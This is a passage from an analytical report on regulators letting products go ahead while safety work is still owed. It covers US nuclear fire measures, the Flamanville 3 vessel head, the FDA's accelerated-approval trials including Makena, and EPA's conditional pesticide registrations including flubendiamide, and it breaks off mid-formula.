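Fire protection in US plants is a well-documented example. On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety. *Nuclear Safety* (2008), an investigation by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes what followed.

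The NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, issued detailed rules in 1980. Plants already running had to ensure that one complete set of the cables and equipment needed for a safe shutdown would survive a fire. They could separate it from the duplicate set by more than 20 feet, with nothing flammable in between, and install fire detectors and sprinklers. Or they could put it behind a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours, or for one hour if they also installed detectors and sprinklers. Newer plants had similar terms in their licences.

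The 1980 rules were transitional for plants already running. Many older plants could not comply, and by 2001 NRC had granted more than 900 exemptions to those that showed they could shut down safely in another way. The deferred obligations came later, when plants learned that the required protection they had installed was defective.

Much of the trouble came from fire wraps, which plants fitted around cables as barriers. A widely used wrap called Thermo-Lag had passed its manufacturer's tests but failed new ones in the late 1980s. In 1992 NRC's Inspector General found that the agency and the plants had accepted falsified test results. Small-scale tests in 1993 raised doubts about another wrap, Hemyc. NRC began large-scale testing only in 2001, found that Hemyc did not last the required hour, and told plants in 2006 how to correct the problem.

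Plants could use interim safeguards, which NRC calls interim compensatory measures, without asking for approval first. Most of these were fire watches, in which employees looked for signs of fire while staying in one place or patrolling the plant. At one plant GAO visited, staff had kept up fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals in fire barrier openings.

A patrol can raise the alarm, but unlike a fire barrier, it cannot keep the cables working while others put the fire out. If a fire starts at a random moment, it burns for half an hour on average before an hourly patrol comes by, unless a detector picks it up first. A sound one-hour wrap would protect the cables throughout that time. NRC inspectors reported that some plants relied too heavily on hourly patrols when they should have been making repairs.

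The NRC told plants in its guidance to make repairs promptly, and from 1997 it warned that it would consider enforcement if a plant missed the first available opportunity without a good reason. The agency never set a time limit and kept no central record of which plants were using interim measures or for how long. The inspectors stationed at each plant said they always knew about the measures there, but this information rarely reached headquarters.

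Some substitutes for physical protection became permanent. In what NRC calls operator manual actions, staff leave the control room during a fire to turn a valve or stop a pump by hand. One site had approval for 584 such actions. At another, workers would have had to complete more than 20 of them within 25 minutes. In inspections from 2000 onwards, NRC found that plants were also relying on manual actions it had never approved in writing. In 2006 it gave them until March 2009 to change the plant or apply for an exemption. Most of the plants GAO visited preferred to apply for exemptions or switch to newer rules based on each plant's fire risk, because physical changes would take too many resources.

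GAO recommended in June 2008 that NRC define how long an interim measure could last, identify the plants that had passed the limit, and set deadlines for them. According to the online page for GAO's *Nuclear Safety*, NRC essentially disagreed. It conceded that long-lasting interim measures were "less than ideal" but argued that they created no safety concern, because a plant has several independent layers of protection and inspectors check a sample of them. In April 2009 NRC said it considered the recommendation closed. It finished a central database of exemptions that December. GAO's 2012 follow-up, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that NRC still had not adopted the recommendation on interim measures, although it had taken some other actions.

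NRC had evidence for its position. Plants reported 125 fires between 1995 and 2007, and none threatened a safe shutdown. That is good evidence about ordinary fires, but not about the rare, severe cable fires that the barriers are for. If a fire as serious as the one at Browns Ferry happened on average once in every 2,000 years of reactor operation, the country's 104 reactors would have had about an even chance of going those 13 years without one. NRC may have been right that the remaining risk was small, but it lacked the records to check.

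### Sump clogging, 1996 to 2019

The other long-running American case concerns the insulation on reactor pipes. If a large pipe breaks in a pressurised-water reactor, emergency pumps first cool the core with water from a tank. When the tank runs low, they draw the spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the containment building. The escaping steam can tear insulation off nearby pipes, and the debris can clog the screens that protect the pumps. At the Swedish reactor Barsebäck 2 in 1992, a valve opened by mistake and the loosened insulation blocked screens far sooner than engineers had expected.

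The NRC opened Generic Safety Issue 191 (GSI-191) in 1996 to find out whether US pressurised-water reactors had the same weakness. In 2003 it asked operators either to confirm that their sumps would work or to describe interim safeguards, such as extra training and more thorough cleaning inside the containment building. It then asked them, in Generic Letter 2004-02, to analyse their plants and complete any changes by the end of 2007.

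Operators installed much larger screens, many by that date or soon afterwards, but NRC granted extensions and the issue remained open. Tests had shown that chemicals in the spilled water could react with debris to form deposits that block a screen more thoroughly. Very fine fibres could also pass through a screen and collect in the core, and researchers had to work out how much of this material a reactor could tolerate. NRC closed GSI-191 in July 2019, almost 23 years after opening it and more than 11 years after the date in the generic letter, but continued to review individual plants.

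The 11-year overrun was probably less serious than it sounds, because the hardware that dealt with the most obvious danger arrived early and most of the remaining time went to gathering evidence about smaller and less certain effects. The average risk in 2015 was almost certainly well below the risk in 1996. The case also shows that a generous first deadline can rest on a misunderstanding of the work. In 2004 NRC was asking mainly for a hardware repair, but nobody yet knew enough chemistry to say how large the repair had to be.

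As with the fire watches, there was no hold point, so the reactors kept running while the work was late.

### Flamanville 3 and the vessel head

The Flamanville 3 reactor in Normandy had a known fault before it first ran. Parts of its pressure vessel, the steel container that holds the fuel and the water around it, contained too much carbon, which could make the steel less able to stop a crack from spreading. The affected areas were in the bottom of the vessel and in its lid, called the closure head, which weighs about 100 tonnes.

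The reactor's builder, Areva NP (now Framatome), had installed the vessel in January 2014. ASN (2018), a notice from the French nuclear regulator, dates the disclosure of the fault to the end of 2014, while World Nuclear News' *ASN allows longer use of Flamanville EPR vessel head* (2023) gives April 2015. Areva probably told the regulator some months before the public. By both dates, the vessel was already in place. A replacement head could be lowered onto it, but replacing the bottom would have meant taking out the whole vessel.

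Areva tested the steel and sent its conclusions to ASN in December 2016. According to World Nuclear News' *ASN gives final opinion on Flamanville EPR vessel*, the regulator concluded in October 2017 that the vessel could go into service if the operator, EDF, carried out special inspections during operation. ASN could not confirm that such inspections were possible on the vessel's head, so it ruled that the head could not be used beyond 2024. The public consultation had drawn more than 13,000 comments. The European Commission had made ASN's approval of the reactor a precondition for EDF's takeover of Areva's reactor business.

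ASN made this binding on 9 October 2018. It authorised use of the vessel, required tests of how the steel ages at high temperature, and limited use of the head to the end of 2024. ASN set that limit to compensate for checks that EDF might not be able to do, not because it had judged the steel in the head to be worse than the steel below.

EDF expected at the time to start the reactor in autumn 2019. Construction ran late, partly because of defective welds, and in December 2022 EDF postponed fuel loading again, to early 2024. Framatome then asked ASN to move the deadline. The new head was not due until the second half of 2024, so keeping the old deadline would have meant shutting the reactor down within months of starting it. On 31 May 2023, ASN (2023) announced that the old head could stay until the first refuelling outage, which it expected 15 to 18 months after commissioning. It added that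 EDF would have to reconsider replacing the head before start-up if the project was significantly delayed again.

ASN authorised commissioning on 7 May 2024, only slightly later than planned, and EDF began loading fuel the next day. Work on the vessel head was still outstanding, and according to ASN's annual report for 2024, the authorisation also set deadlines for replacing heat exchangers in the cooling system and the bodies of two safety valves. After public consultations, ASN also required EDF to regularly update the public and a local information commission on the start-up tests.

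Under the authorisation, EDF had to raise the reactor's power in stages, with hold points it could not pass until the regulator agreed. The regulator was ASN, which became part of a larger authority called ASNR in 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the regulator agreed in January 2025 to let tests continue beyond 25% of full power. EDF then stopped the reactor from February to April for checks and maintenance. Before allowing the reactor past 80%, ASNR inspected the plant several times and reviewed the incidents that EDF reported. The reactor first reached full power on 14 December 2025, 19 months after fuel loading and about half a year later than EDF had planned.

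These hold points resemble the steps that Brennan described in 1961, but none of them required EDF to replace the head. That obligation was tied to the refuelling outage, which was delayed as the start-up tests dragged on.

The outage began on 26 September 2026. EDF expects the full inspection to take 350 days and cost several hundred million euros, and replacing the head is among the largest jobs, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie*. Vos Actualités' *350 jours d’arrêt et déjà un incident* (2026) reports that operators were still shutting the reactor down on 1 October when a faulty sensor set off some of its safety systems, harming no one. So the old head was still in place then. The new one is ready, as Révolution Énergétique's *L’EPR de Flamanville entre officiellement en phase d’exploitation* reported in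 spring 2026.

| | Reactor starts | Old head goes out of use | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in October 2018 | autumn 2019 | end of 2024 | about 4 years, by ASN's count |
| Plan in May 2023 | early 2024 | first refuelling outage | 15 to 18 months |
| What happened | fuel loaded May 2024 | outage began September 2026 | nearly 29 months |

### Did the deadline give way to cost?

One reading of this history is that money took priority over a safety deadline. EDF was by then more than a decade late, and France's national audit office later put the project's cost at about €23.7 billion in 2023 prices, against an original estimate of €3.3 billion. Vos Actualités takes this view, writing that EDF put a reactor with a known defect into service to avoid further delay.

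Defenders of the extension can answer that EDF's delay in starting the reactor had reduced the risk, because the old head would be used less before any given date. ASN made this argument, noting that about 18 months of use was much less than the roughly four years it had accepted in 2018.

The figures mostly support the defenders. The head was in use for nearly 29 months, much longer than ASN expected in 2023 but well short of the four years the first plan allowed. The reactor was stopped or at low power for much of that time. By late September 2026 it had produced 9.9 terawatt-hours of electricity, about what a plant of its size would produce in eight and a half months at full power. Four years at 80% of full output would have produced about 45 terawatt-hours, more than four times as much.

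Electricity output is an imperfect measure of wear on a steel lid. Steel ages with time at high temperature, even when the reactor produces little power, and each shutdown and restart changes the temperature and pressure. Flamanville 3 had many shutdowns, including two that lasted several months during 2025. Boursorama's *Nucléaire français : l'EPR de Flamanville mis à l'arrêt pour "contrôles"* (2026) describes others after a storm in January 2026 and for checks on the main coolant pumps in July. A new reactor may go through more of these cycles in two years than an established one. The lid's exposure was therefore lower in hours and in output, but it is unclear whether the steel was heated and cooled fewer times.

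The comparison with four years is also weak because ASN does not appear to have set that figure by calculating how long the head would be safe. ASN first ruled, in June 2017, that EDF would have to replace the head once a new one had been made, so the date depended at least partly on how long manufacturing would take. ASN accepted four years when no replacement existed, which doesn't show that 29 months was justified when one was nearly ready.

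By 2023 EDF had three options. It could start the reactor and stop it during 2024 to replace the head, start it and replace the head at the refuelling outage, or replace the head before starting. ASN gave safety reasons against the first option. A special stoppage would interrupt the start-up tests, add a delicate shutdown and restart, and expose workers to more radiation. These are good reasons, but they do not apply to the third option, because a reactor that has never run does not need to be shut down and its head is not yet radioactive. The objection ASN reported to the third option was that it would delay start-up by about another year.

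Both readings are partly right. The short expected period of use made the extension defensible, but the reason for starting without the new head, rather than waiting for it, was to avoid another year's delay. That may well have been the correct choice. France got a large source of low-carbon electricity sooner, ASN had already concluded that the steel was strong enough for service, and EDF found the plant's early faults a year earlier. The decision still gave up some safety margin to avoid delay, and the comparison with 2018 understates that trade-off.

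ASN failed to control delays after commissioning. In 2023 it warned that EDF would have to reconsider replacing the head before start-up if the project was significantly delayed again. But the first refuelling outage could slip from 15 or 18 months after fuel loading to almost 29 without breaching the condition. A separate French rule limited the delay by requiring a new reactor to begin its first full inspection within 30 months of fuel loading. That gave EDF until early November 2026, and it began about six weeks before the limit. Because a reactor that runs less uses less fuel, tying the deadline to refuelling made it roughly follow the reactor's use, which a calendar date would not have done.

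The head replacement is still scheduled for the outage, but in June 2026 Révolution Énergétique's *Réacteur nucléaire EPR de Flamanville* reported that EDF had asked ASNR to let it postpone some of the pressure equipment checks due at the same time, so as to keep the outage to 350 days. Operators of other French reactors sometimes spread out checks in this way, and the decision rests with ASNR. Replacing the head is harder to postpone because ASN specified both the part and the outage in which EDF must replace it. If EDF restarts the reactor in 2027 with the old head, anyone will be able to see that it has broken the condition.

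### What the recent US reforms change

US licensing had already moved away from the system used in the Fermi case. In 1989 NRC created a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. The company and NRC agree at the start on a list of inspections, tests and analyses, and on the result required for each. The company can't load fuel until NRC finds that the finished plant has met all of these requirements. This answers part of Douglas's objection, because the standard is fixed before the company has spent the money to build the plant. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia went through this process, and NRC made the finding for the first of them in August 2022.

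Developers of new designs have since gone back to two-step licensing, for much the same reason that Brennan gave. They want to start building before the design is final. Kairos Power, for example, received a construction permit for its Hermes test reactor in December 2023 but still needed a separate licence to operate it.

An executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 requires NRC to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026 so that it decides on an application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months. The order does not list any safety work that a company may leave until after start-up. It also cannot override the Atomic Energy Act, which still requires a finding of adequate protection before a reactor operates.

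The time limit could nevertheless increase the number of deferred obligations. An NRC reviewer who reaches the eighteenth month with a question unanswered can recommend refusal, or approval on the condition that the company answer it later. Refusing a nearly complete application is harder, so some questions that a slower review would have settled may become conditions. This will depend on how the final rules treat an incomplete answer and on whether NRC tracks such conditions better than it tracked fire watches.

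A second order from the same day set up a programme in which the Department of Energy authorises some test reactors under its own powers, without an NRC licence. The goal was for at least three to sustain a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. The reactors are experimental and most are small, so less is at stake than at a large power station. But the department is both trying to get the reactors built and deciding whether they are safe enough to run. Congress ended that combination of jobs when it abolished the AEC.

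## How often is the owed work done, and what happens when it is not?

Companies finish most of the work they owe, but often late. No rate can be calculated for nuclear regulation because the NRC kept no central record of its interim fire measures. Two other US agencies, the FDA and EPA, publish lists of owed studies with due dates. Of the drug trials on the FDA's list that researchers could check by September 2021, more than half were late. EPA's pesticide records were for many years too poor to show how often companies missed their due dates.

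### How accelerated approval works

A company normally has to show that a new drug benefits patients, for instance by helping them live longer, before selling it in the United States. Under accelerated approval, evidence from a surrogate endpoint is enough at first, but the company owes a confirmatory trial of the benefit itself by a date agreed with the FDA.

A US accelerated approval covers an indication, meaning one use of a drug in one group of patients, so a drug can lose one indication and keep others. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the indication to regular approval. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the indication. Nothing happens automatically on the due date, because the approval has no expiry clause. In the European Union, a company has to renew a conditional approval every year.

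The programme does save patients time, bringing important drugs to market about three years earlier than the traditional route, according to an estimate cited in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

### How late the trials are

Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, examined every accelerated approval from January 2012 to July 2021. The 140 indications came with 177 requirements for follow-up trials, with a median deadline of 3.5 years after approval. By 15 September 2021, 100 of the requirements had closed or reached their deadline, and 54 of those were late.

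| Status in September 2021 | Requirements | Median time past the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Closed by the deadline | 46 | none |
| Closed late | 27 | 1.0 year |
| Indication withdrawn late | 3 | 1.4 years |
| Still open after the deadline | 24 | 1.8 years so far |

The 46 punctual cases are not all finished trials. A requirement also counted as closed if the FDA had excused the company from it.

The chance of being late was probably somewhat higher than 54%, because the count included trials with later deadlines only if they had finished on time. A trial due in 2023, for example, was counted only if the company had already closed the requirement. The other 77 requirements were not yet due, but companies had already told the FDA that 14 trials were behind schedule.

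The one-year median covers only the late trials that had closed. The 24 still open had already overrun by longer, and their delays were growing. A regulator who accepted a company's date in those years should have expected the company to miss it about half the time, usually by a year or more.

Trials outside cancer were late much more often (15 of 16) than cancer trials (39 of 84). But 14 of those 16 trials concerned blood disorders, so the result is weak evidence about other diseases.

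Deshmukh and colleagues could not identify why the trials were late. The reason matters for deciding whether to launch first, because only delay caused by the launch counts against it. According to Medical Economics, the inspector general of the US health department named advances in the standard of care and changes in who owned the drug as two common difficulties. An early launch can contribute to the first, because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

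The HHS inspector general's September 2022 report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, gives a lower figure. It covers all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's main drug centre granted from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those 104 (34%) had at least one trial past its original completion date.

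The 34% is the share of unfinished trials that were overdue at one moment. It leaves out trials that finished late and counts those not yet due as on time. Many trials were not yet due in 2022, since the FDA had granted a quarter of the 278 approvals in the previous two years. The 54% is a better guide to the chance that a new obligation will overrun.

TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for open trial results, quotes the inspector general's finding that 14 of 37 overdue trials were more than a year late. Trials for four approvals were between five and nearly twelve years late. The FDA had granted one of these approvals in 1996, for midodrine, a drug for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up. In August 2010 the agency proposed withdrawing the drug because no trial had confirmed its benefit, which was a condition of the approval. Doctors objected, as did patients who had come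 to depend on it, and within weeks the FDA said the drug would stay available.

HHS OIG estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the two large public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of these drugs may work, but the insurers paid for them without knowing which ones did.

The record looks better over a longer period. Figures in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* show that the FDA granted 111 accelerated approvals in the programme's first two decades. By the end of 2021, 88 had become regular approvals and 5 were still unresolved, which leaves 18 withdrawn. Few companies avoid the obligation permanently, but patients may take a drug for years before anyone knows whether it works.

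A company can meet its obligation to run confirmatory trials in full without showing that its drug helps patients live longer or feel better. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* looked at 38 drugs approved from 2012 to 2017 and found that for 23 of them, every required confirmatory trial again used a surrogate endpoint as its main measure.

A trial can also be on schedule and still take many years. The FDA gave Biogen nine years to confirm the benefit of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, as *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* notes. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 after poor sales and stopped the trial before the deadline, so the trial never showed whether the drug helped patients. It had enrolled about 1,000 patients at more than 200 sites.

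### Better drugs get their answers sooner

Tibau and colleagues studied 102 cancer indications that had moved from accelerated to regular approval by August 2024. The median time between the two approvals was 3.1 years. It was 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running when the FDA granted accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it was not.

Part of this difference arises because a trial that begins before approval will finish sooner after approval, even if it takes just as long. The head start itself protects patients, because exposure only begins to accumulate when the drug goes on sale.

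Drugs that proved more useful also converted to regular approval sooner. The median time to conversion was 2.2 years for drugs whose confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer, and 3.7 years for the rest. It was 4.6 years for drugs with a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent safety warning, and 2.9 years for those without one. In Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'*, Tibau said that a long wait should be an early sign of limited benefit.

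This fits the worry that the longest delays come in the worst cases, but it doesn't prove that companies deliberately delay bad news. A large effect often shows up clearly sooner, while a small one takes more time and more patients to detect. The study also measured the total wait rather than the time past the deadline, and it left out 34 indications that were still open.

*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues, 2025) found that companies or the FDA had withdrawn 31 of 167 cancer indications by August 2024, 9 of them because confirmatory data were missing. The withdrawn indications had been on the market for a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years if it was not. Starting the trial early therefore seems to shorten the time patients spend on unproven drugs,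 including those that turn out not to work, although few of the withdrawn indications had no trial running at approval.

### What Congress changed in 2022

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which Congress passed in December 2022, lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, or within a set time afterwards. The agency must specify the trial's conditions by the date of approval, and these may include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every six months. FDORA also created a shorter procedure for withdrawing approval and made it an offence for a company not to pursue the trial with due diligence.

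Because the FDA can insist on an early start, approval becomes a hold point, at least for the beginning of the trial. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said it would generally consider a trial under way once enrolment had begun, if the trial had a realistic completion date and the company's plans gave enough assurance of meeting it.

Companies seem to have responded quickly to FDORA. Of the 11 new drugs and biological products that received accelerated approval in 2023, all but one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had a confirmatory trial running or finished at the time, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. The FDA had also begun to turn down applications whose confirmatory trials were not far enough along. But the change is smaller than it looks, because about three quarters of the cancer indications whose status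 was settled by 2024 already had a trial running at approval, and most of those approvals came long before FDORA.

Later figures on overdue trials are encouraging but hard to interpret. In a 2026 conference abstract, *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano counted 24 overdue requirements at the start of that year, with a median delay of 4.6 months and a maximum of 59 months. Deshmukh and colleagues had also found 24 overdue requirements in 2021, but with a median delay of 1.8 years. The two groups selected their cases differently, and trials that have only just come due lower the median. The withdrawal of older drugs with very late trials may also have contributed to the fall.

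The abstract estimates how many people each open question concerns. About 334 Americans had the rare cancer that one of the drugs treats, and roughly 34,000 to 36,000 were eligible for adagrasib, a lung cancer drug. These figures count everyone who could receive each drug, whether or not they took it, so they are an upper limit on exposure at one point in time.

FDORA leaves much to the FDA's judgement. The act set up a council within the agency to keep accelerated approvals consistent. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) raised concerns about 3 of the 24 drugs it reviewed and recommended that the FDA define when staff must ask the council for advice. According to HHS OIG, the FDA did not accept this recommendation.

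### Conditional registration of pesticides

US law requires EPA to find that a pesticide will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment" before registering it in the ordinary way. EPA weighs costs against benefits to make this finding, so a registered product can still cause some harm. Food residues must meet a separate, stricter safety standard.

Conditional registration of a near-copy of a pesticide already on sale depends only on whether approval would significantly increase the risk of unreasonable effects. A new use of an existing pesticide, such as spraying it on another crop, must pass the same test, and the company must also supply satisfactory data about that use. Because the test concerns added risk, a copy of a fairly harmful pesticide can pass if farmers would otherwise have bought the original.

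A new active ingredient has no original to compare it with, so EPA must judge the risk of the ingredient itself and find that using it is in the public interest. A federal appeals court enforced the public-interest requirement in 2017, when it struck down the conditional registration of a product containing nanosilver, tiny particles of silver that kill bacteria on plastics and textiles. EPA had argued that the product would replace older ones that release more silver, and had assumed that manufacturers would not also add nanosilver to goods that previously contained no silver. The court found no adequate evidence for that assumption.

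Companies typically get one to four years to deliver the missing data. GAO's *EPA Should Take Steps to Improve Its Oversight of Conditional Registrations* (2013) concluded that nobody knew whether they did so.

EPA's database listed 16,156 active registrations and classed 11,205 of them, or 69%, as conditional. The conditional count was far too high because staff could not change a product's status in the database after the company had delivered its data. They had also used "conditional" for other things, such as approvals that depended on a label change. EPA could have found the correct number only by checking the paper file for each product.

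The database could not flag a missing study either. EPA relied on 20 product managers, each responsible for about 800 registrations, who kept track with spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory. GAO had reported in 1986 that EPA could not monitor these obligations without searching its files by hand. EPA replied that it was developing an automated system, but 27 years later it still did not have one.

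The clearest failure involved a weedkiller containing foramsulfuron. EPA registered the product conditionally in November 2002 and required two studies of its effects on land and water plants by December 2004. The agency could have acted once that deadline passed, but it didn't discover that the studies were missing until 2012, during the routine review that each pesticide undergoes every 15 years. It contacted the company, learned that it did not intend to do the studies, and cancelled the registration in February 2013. Other products with the same ingredient stayed on sale.

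Sometimes the regulator had not done its work. In 2001, before EPA registered the insecticide acetamiprid, a company sent the agency a study of its effects on honeybees. EPA found during its 2012 review that it had never assessed the study. A list of late companies would not have revealed this, so a useful record also has to track whether the regulator has reviewed what companies submit.

EPA answered that the gaps in its records had not created additional risk, because it had found each product safe enough before registering it. Officials also said they had reviewed 544 conditional registrations from 2004 to 2010 and concluded that companies had completed 96% of the required actions on time. GAO could not verify this because EPA could not find some of the documents, and others did not clearly show whether the data had arrived on time or whether anyone had reviewed them.

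The 96% may be roughly right. When EPA published a table of conditionally registered active ingredients in 2014, it said that the vast majority of companies had submitted their data (AgroPages, *U.S. EPA Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration Web Page*, 2014). But a study can arrive late and still count as submitted. EPA's *Status of Conditional Registrations under FIFRA sec. 3(c)(7)(C)* (2016) lists as "satisfied" two plant studies that were due on 1 June 2008 and received on 13 February 2009. The table gives both dates, so outsiders can now calculate the delay.

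EPA accepted all of GAO's recommendations. According to GAO's follow-up, by June 2024 EPA had an automated system that reports the status of each conditional registration. EPA had also stopped granting conditional registrations for new active ingredients, though it still grants them for new products and new uses. EPA's *Status of Conditional Registrations under FIFRA sec.3(c)(7)(C) from 2000 through 2023* describes few of the earlier requirements as unfinished.

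In *Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess*, NRDC, an environmental group that had challenged EPA's practice, called on the agency to cancel every conditional registration that lacked toxicity data and to grant new ones only in a pressing public health crisis. Industry representatives told GAO that missing data posed little risk to the public, because EPA had already judged the products against the legal standard. That argument is reasonable for a near-copy of a familiar product but weaker for a new ingredient, where the missing study might have changed EPA's judgement.

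### Why the two records are hard to compare

A pesticide company that meets 96% of its deadlines is not necessarily more diligent than a drug company that meets half. Testing a chemical on algae takes a few months, while a confirmatory drug trial may need hundreds of patients and several years.

Drug trials and pesticide studies also have different purposes. A confirmatory trial mainly tests whether a drug works. If it is late, patients may endure side effects or miss a better treatment while taking a drug that does nothing for them, but they have a serious disease and may reasonably accept that risk. Most pesticide studies test for harm, often to people and wildlife that gain nothing from the product.

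Finishing the owed work late does not always cause harm. If a late trial confirms that a drug works, the patients who took it in the meantime benefited from it. A product can also do damage that the owed work would not have revealed even if it had been finished on time. EPA conditionally registered the weedkiller Imprelis in August 2010, and within a year it was killing spruces and pines. According to GAO, EPA explained that the outstanding data concerned human health and that the agency's standard requirements did not include a test on trees.

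The regulators also choose which products get conditions. The FDA uses accelerated approval where a full trial would take a long time, so slow trials are common among the drugs it selects. The EPA can refuse a product if it thinks a gap in the data is important, so the gaps it accepts should be less worrying. If either agency became stricter about which products it allowed, its completion rate could improve without any company working faster.

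For these reasons, the drug figures are a fair basis for predicting delays in other long and difficult studies, but not how much harm the delays will do.

### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 for women who were carrying one baby and had already delivered prematurely. In a trial of 463 women, about 37% of those given the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. The company owed a larger trial to show whether the babies were healthier.

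That trial had begun in 2009, so Makena would have met the main requirement Congress added in 2022. But recruitment was very slow. American doctors were already prescribing the hormone, and few women would risk getting a placebo instead, so most participants came from other countries, mainly Russia and Ukraine. The drug also changed owners several times. The trial finished in 2019, 64 months late according to BioPharma Dive.

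The result, announced in March 2019, was negative. Among about 1,700 women, 11.0% of those on the drug and 11.5% of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks. Serious complications in newborns were about equally common in both groups.

In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 to recommend withdrawing Makena. No other drug was approved for this purpose, and Makena's owner argued that it might still help women at higher risk, because the women in the new trial had a much lower risk of premature birth than those in the first. But a drug that has not shown a benefit can still have side effects, and keeping it on the market makes it harder to recruit women for a better trial.

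The FDA's drug centre formally proposed withdrawing Makena's approval on 5 October 2020. The company asked for a hearing, which the agency granted in August 2021 and held in October 2022. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market. In March 2023 Covis, the drug's last owner, offered to withdraw it but wanted several months to wind down sales. The FDA refused and ended the approval immediately on 6 April 2023.

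Makena was withdrawn 49 months after the result was announced. Catherine Hwang and colleagues, whose study Healio describes, found shorter gaps for four cancer indications, which were withdrawn between 1 and 47 months after their first published negative results.

The failed trial alone did little to limit the use of Makena. According to a headline in Pink Sheet's *OIG Accelerated Approval Report Spotlights Financial Costs Ahead Of Congressional Debate* (2022), insurance coverage of the drug did not change afterwards. Managed Healthcare Executive reports the inspector general's estimate that Medicaid spent nearly $700 million on it from 2018 to 2021.

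The shorter procedure in FDORA came too late to make much difference to Makena. The FDA first used it on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. It proposed the withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it in February 2024, taking less than eight months, compared with 30 for Makena. But the company had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021, so less was at stake. According to Pink Sheet, the head of the FDA's cancer centre still called the withdrawal "arduous" and said that such cases keep reviewers from working on other drugs.

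### Flubendiamide

EPA tried to avoid a long dispute over the insecticide flubendiamide by settling in advance what would happen if the results were bad. It conditionally registered the chemical for Bayer CropScience and Nichino America on 1 August 2008, though it was already concerned that flubendiamide might build up in ponds and streams and harm the small animals that live on the bottom. The companies thought strips of vegetation beside treated fields would keep the chemical out of the water. They owed EPA further studies, which came to include monitoring water near farms.

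Unusually, the companies also agreed that if EPA concluded from the data that continued use would cause unreasonable harm to the environment, they would request cancellation of their own registrations within a week of being told.

EPA expected to decide in 2013, but extended the registrations while the companies gathered more data. On 29 January 2016 it told them that flubendiamide breaks down into a more toxic substance, which lasts a long time in water and sediment, and that continued use would cause unreasonable harm. It asked for the cancellation requests by 5 February, but both companies refused.

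Bayer and Nichino argued that EPA had relied on theoretical models when measurements from ponds and streams showed concentrations below harmful levels. They also said the agreement was unlawful. When EPA cancels an ordinary registration because of the product's risks, the company can demand a full hearing on the science, and Bayer and Nichino said EPA could not make them give up that right in return for a registration.

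EPA published a notice of intent to cancel on 4 March 2016, under the part of the law that deals with broken conditions. That part limits a hearing to whether the company has met the condition and what should happen to remaining stocks, and allows 75 days for it. The companies had plainly not requested cancellation, so their main remaining argument was that the condition did not bind them.

An EPA administrative judge ruled against the companies on 1 June, and the agency's Environmental Appeals Board upheld the cancellation on 29 July. The companies had sold flubendiamide for nearly eight years under a condition that they challenged only when EPA invoked it.

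| | Makena | Flubendiamide |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | February 2011 | August 2008 |
| Negative result or finding | March 2019 | January 2016 |
| Formal proposal to withdraw | October 2020 | March 2016 |
| Final decision | April 2023 | July 2016 |
| Time from proposal to decision | 30 months | 5 months |

The fairest comparison is the time from proposal to decision, because the earlier dates mark different stages. The Makena trial reported its results in March 2019, whereas in January 2016 EPA finished studying flubendiamide data it had been receiving for years. The flubendiamide agreement did not make the companies cooperate, but it was still valuable because it replaced a long argument about ecology with the simple question of whether they had sent a letter.

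The companies' complaint about fairness has some merit, since EPA both judged the science and triggered the penalty, and no independent scientists reviewed its conclusion at the hearing. Such an agreement would be easier to defend if an outside panel decided whether the data justified the penalty. But Bayer and Nichino were large, experienced companies that knew the terms in 2008 and could have finished their studies before launching.

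After the cancellation, farmers were still allowed to spray the stocks they already had, and the breakdown product that had settled in ponds and streams stayed there.

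## What does commercial pressure do to the promise?

Bayer and Nichino accepted EPA's terms for flubendiamide when they needed permission to sell it, and fought those terms once they had a business to protect. A company can make a promise sincerely and still have much less reason to keep it after launch.

### Why a promise weakens after launch

Suppose the owed work costs a company C. If the company leaves the work undone, there is a chance q that the regulator fines it an amount F, and a chance r that it loses a permission worth V. A company that cares only about money does the work if

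C < qF + rV

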